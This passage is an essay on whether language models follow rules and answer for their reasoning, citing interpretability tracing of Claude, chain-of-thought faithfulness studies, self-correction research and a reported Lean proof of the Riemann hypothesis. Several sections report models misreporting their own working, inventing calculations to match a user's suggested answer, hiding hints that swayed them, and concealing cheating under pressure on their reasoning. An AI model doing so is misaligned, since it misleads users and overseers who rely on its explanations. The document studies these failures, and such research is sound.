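The calculations inside a language model are hard to read because each artificial neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for parts of Claude, made up of 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer. Because the substitute is approximate, they then suppressed or swapped features in Claude itself to see whether its answers changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

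When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One path estimates the total, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for totals near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and its features for 6 and 9 lead to a feature for totals ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Neither path carries a 1. If the rough path had estimated the total at about 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also the answer a pupil gets if she forgets to carry. A teacher who saw only the 85 would probably explain carrying, even though the machine's mistake was a bad estimate.

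The researchers asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced how it produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to explain and to add in different ways, neither of which required its explanation to match its method. It learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever inside it produced the right totals.

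Claude conformed to the rules of addition, but it did not follow the rule it stated, because that rule played no part in producing 95. One might say that it followed a different rule, namely that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Claude uses this very generally. The same feature is active when Claude predicts the end of an astronomical measurement that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, and when it fills in the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, counting from 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two 9s, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. But general use doesn't show that Claude grasps a rule, since a binary adder also applies one procedure to every sum without grasping it as a rule. On Hacker's account, a rule-follower cites the rule to justify what it does. This would count against Claude, because it cites a rule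 it didn't use.

A correct total is poor evidence about which rule a machine is using, because there are many ways to add correctly without the schoolbook method. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a part of a model that adds by working out several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, it calculates that the total leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. Those three remainders fit 4 and 24 as well as 14, so it needs other remainders to determine the answer.

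Claude had to answer 36 + 59 in one word, so it couldn't write out any working. When a model does write out the columns, it computes each new piece of text from what it has already written, so a carried 1 that it has written down can contribute to the total. The result for 36 + 59 shows that a model's description of a sum done in a single step can be false, but not that written working never affects the answer.

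People also misdescribe how they reach their judgements. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. So a false account of one's reasoning doesn't by itself show that one doesn't reason.

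A person who says she followed a rule may accept it as her standard even if she actually took a short cut. Suppose a shopkeeper estimates that a bill comes to about 92, sees that the last digit must be 5 and says "95". When a customer objects, she adds up the columns on paper and abides by the result. If she says she carried a 1 the first time, she misdescribes her method, but she still holds herself to the schoolbook rule. Tracing how Claude computes a single sum doesn't show whether it holds itself to the rule too. To find that out, one would have to challenge its totals. Tracing doesn't show whether Claude is responsible for its answers either, because responsibility doesn't depend on how accurately one reports one's own workings. The shopkeeper is answerable for the bill even if she misremembers how she added it up, and a till would not become answerable by printing a perfect record of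 its circuits.

In other cases, the steps inside the model are ones that a person might give. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude also used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route. These results are good evidence that one represented fact led to another. They can't settle whether Claude meets Boghossian's taking condition, because the depressive's first thought also leads to his second, though he doesn't infer the second from the first.

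### Whether reasoning traces reveal what changed an answer

Researchers can test a model's account of its reasoning without looking inside the model, by changing the question and checking whether the account mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

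*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Across models, the trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where the answer changed. This rate depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the models acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time.

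These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A gap that size could reverse the ranking of two similar models, but it can't explain the difference between 40% and 90%. Young also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

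Relying on a hint need not be bad reasoning, since a hint can be evidence, as an expert's opinion is. The fault lies in giving an explanation that leaves the hint out. If a trace argues from chemistry that the answer is A, but the model would have answered C without the hint, then the chemistry was not enough to lead it to A, which counts against saying that the model drew its conclusion for the reasons it gave. The omission also matters for answerability, because an explanation that leaves out what made the difference is of little use to anyone who asks for reasons. But the experimenters measured how often models disclosed the hint, not whether they had a duty to disclose it. Full disclosure would not establish such a duty, since a flight recorder can give as complete a record as a witness without being obliged to.

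Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because it has to explain why it rejects a bad hint but can use a good one without comment.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see how such accounts go wrong. They compared three calculations:

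| Calculation | What Claude wrote | What the tracing showed |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | Worked steps ending in 0.8 | Claude used the square root of 64, as it wrote |
| The cosine of 23423 | That it had used a calculator | No sign of any calculation, and Claude had no calculator |
| The cosine of 23423, then multiplied by 5, after the user had suggested 4 as the final answer | Worked steps giving 0.8 for the cosine | Claude divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

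The cosine is about 0.755, so the last result was not far off. To confirm the difference, the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested. Claude then changed its working for the cosine to reach the new suggestion, but still gave 8 as the square root of 64, despite some second-guessing.

This resembles the test of telling a robot that a correct total is wrong, and the same model passed it on one problem and failed it on another. So there may be no general answer to whether a model follows the steps it writes. It can follow them when it is able to do the calculation and make them up when it isn't. However, the researchers chose these examples because the tracing worked, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Three calculations can show that a model does both, but not how often it does each.

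Misleading traces also occur when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models can give the same answer to contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Models that write long reasoning traces were more faithful, but not entirely. A model that contradicts itself this way breaks the norm of consistency, whatever the cause, and the conflict is easy to miss because each trace looks sensible alone.

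What a model writes about its shortcuts can change independently of whether it takes them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report about a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the passage, words about cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin trained models to admit when a cue in the question had influenced them, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. These models then learned to exploit such cues for reward, as ordinary models did, but they almost always admitted it. The ordinary models mostly invented reasons for choosing A. We expect someone answerable to admit faults, but also to try to correct them. The models trained to admit influence came closer to a norm of honesty about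 their reasoning without reasoning any better.

### Whether written doubt marks a mistake

Reasoning traces are full of remarks such as "wait" and "let me check". *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched DeepSeek-R1's outputs for 17 such words and phrases, including "recheck" and "think again", and found that "wait" made up about 97.2% of the hits. Counting the word can't show whether the model has noticed anything, just as counting frowns can't show which of two robots rechecks its sums, since one that frowns on a timer might frown more often.

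A better method is to look at what happens around the word. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability a model gave to the answer as its trace went on. In many traces this probability jumps, and "wait" often occurs near the jump. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce another possibility, as in "Wait, but in this case". After it, the model has usually reached its solution, and "wait" introduces a second look or a summary. The earlier "wait" is more like the frown of the robot that rechecks, because it occurs near a real change in what the model is likely to answer, though it may not have caused that change.

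*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) found that removing words such as "wait" made reasoning more efficient, because models often check their work needlessly. If "wait" were essential to reconsidering, models should do much worse without it. The result fits the case of the robot that goes on rechecking after an engineer disconnects its brows. But models might still reconsider using other words, so the result is stronger evidence that the word is unimportant than that reconsidering is.

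Some expressions of doubt do depend on what the model has learned. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name they expected it not to know. It replied that it could find no definite record of him. When they gave it the beginning of a sentence to complete, outside the usual conversation format, it wrote that he played pickleball. They found that in conversations, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. The reply about Batkin therefore depended in the right way on Claude not knowing the answer. This is evidence that a model can hold back when it lacks information, which is part of trying to get things right. Holding back would reduce what Claude was answerable for only if Claude could have been answerable for naming a sport.

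### Whether models find and correct their own mistakes

A system that strives has to find some of its mistakes and try to correct them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined how often models do this without being told they are wrong. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematical problems. They then used another model to mark every place where a trace reached a possible answer, so that they could compare each answer with the next one in the same trace.

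After their first answer, the models repeated the same answer or reached another correct one more than 90% of the time. In most cases, fewer than 2% of the steps from one answer to the next corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures may make the models look more careless than they are. If most first answers are right, most checks should confirm them. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at first and 83 after checking. It gains only three points, but its mistakes fall from 20 to 17, a 15% reduction. That is still poor, but it is a different measure from the 2%.

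Kang and colleagues also counted only what happened after a model's first answer. If a model notices a dropped carry partway through a sum and fixes it before writing a total, they count the correction as part of the first try. The study is therefore good evidence that checking a finished answer contributed little, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the models caught before answering.

The models also did more checking after their first answer on easier problems than on harder ones. Anyone checking for mistakes should check more on the harder problems, where mistakes are more likely. Fleig-Goldstein's condition for commitment, doing as well as one's resources allow, would also favour this. The models seem to have learned that worked solutions contain checks without learning very well when a check is useful.

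To find out what the checks were good for, Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on solutions with six answers did 4.05 percentage points better than those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

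All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may correct themselves much more often. In any case, a low rate of correction is evidence about striving and skill, not about responsibility. A careless accountant is as responsible for their totals as a careful one, which is why we would criticise the careless one more. If the models were responsible for their answers, they would be just as responsible for the mistakes they missed.

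### A prover and a proof checker

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

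Proof checkers are very different machines from those that find proofs. A checker takes a statement and a proof and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It is about as good an example of conforming to norms of reasoning as anyone has built. Several independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof, and two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, a guarantee no human reader offers.

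But a checker does not try to get anything right. When the mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran the proof through several checkers, one of them reached its limit on computing steps in five of the 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A person had to see why it had stopped, raise the limit and run those files again, which solved the problem.

Lean also cannot check whether the statement at the top of a file is the one mathematicians care about, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. If somebody had written an easier statement and named it after Riemann, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of it. People therefore compared the statement with the definition already in Mathlib. They also checked that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. The equation solver has the same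 limitation, since it would treat a miscopied equation like any other.

Claude had to search for an approach that worked. HeadTopics dates the start of serious work to 6 October. Alpöge and Claude first adapted existing methods, had turned to the distribution of primes by 20 October, and found the decisive combination on 15 November. Hindustan Times describes part of that combination. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace the technique, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote, "I guided us to the right situation", but added that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

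Such a search can involve many attempts. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* reports that an Anthropic employee without special mathematical training set a model to work on a prize problem more than 150 years old. The model itself coordinated the work for a day and a half, trying 650 ideas with the help of 60 subordinate agents.

This comes much closer to striving than Newman's chess program did. Lean's rules fix in advance what counts as a valid step, as Newman fixed his test, but they don't determine what to try when a step fails. Somebody or something has to think of another approach, and by Alpöge's account Claude often did. He chose the goal and much of the direction, so the change of method is partly his. The checker could also detect invalid steps for both of them, so the proof is weak evidence that Claude can find its mistakes without help. But people also rely on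 outside checks, and a mathematician who abandons an approach because a colleague found a gap in it is still striving.

The proof also shows that someone can know a result is right without being able to give the reasons for it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments. A machine-written draft for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense" and referred doubters to the Lean code. He has nevertheless put his name to the result and said that he intends to understand it and write it up properly. The Lean and Mathlib communities also committed themselves to the result when they certified it.

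Nobody asked Claude or the checkers to make this kind of commitment, and their success is no substitute for it. Fleig-Goldstein argues that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. It isn't necessary because we hold people responsible for breaking norms. Con-leche accepted the whole proof in about three and a quarter minutes, but that didn't make it answerable for any of the proof. Claude did more, and it could probably explain some steps better than Alpöge currently can. Mathematicians might well ask Claude about those steps first, but they would still expect Alpöge to answer for the proof.
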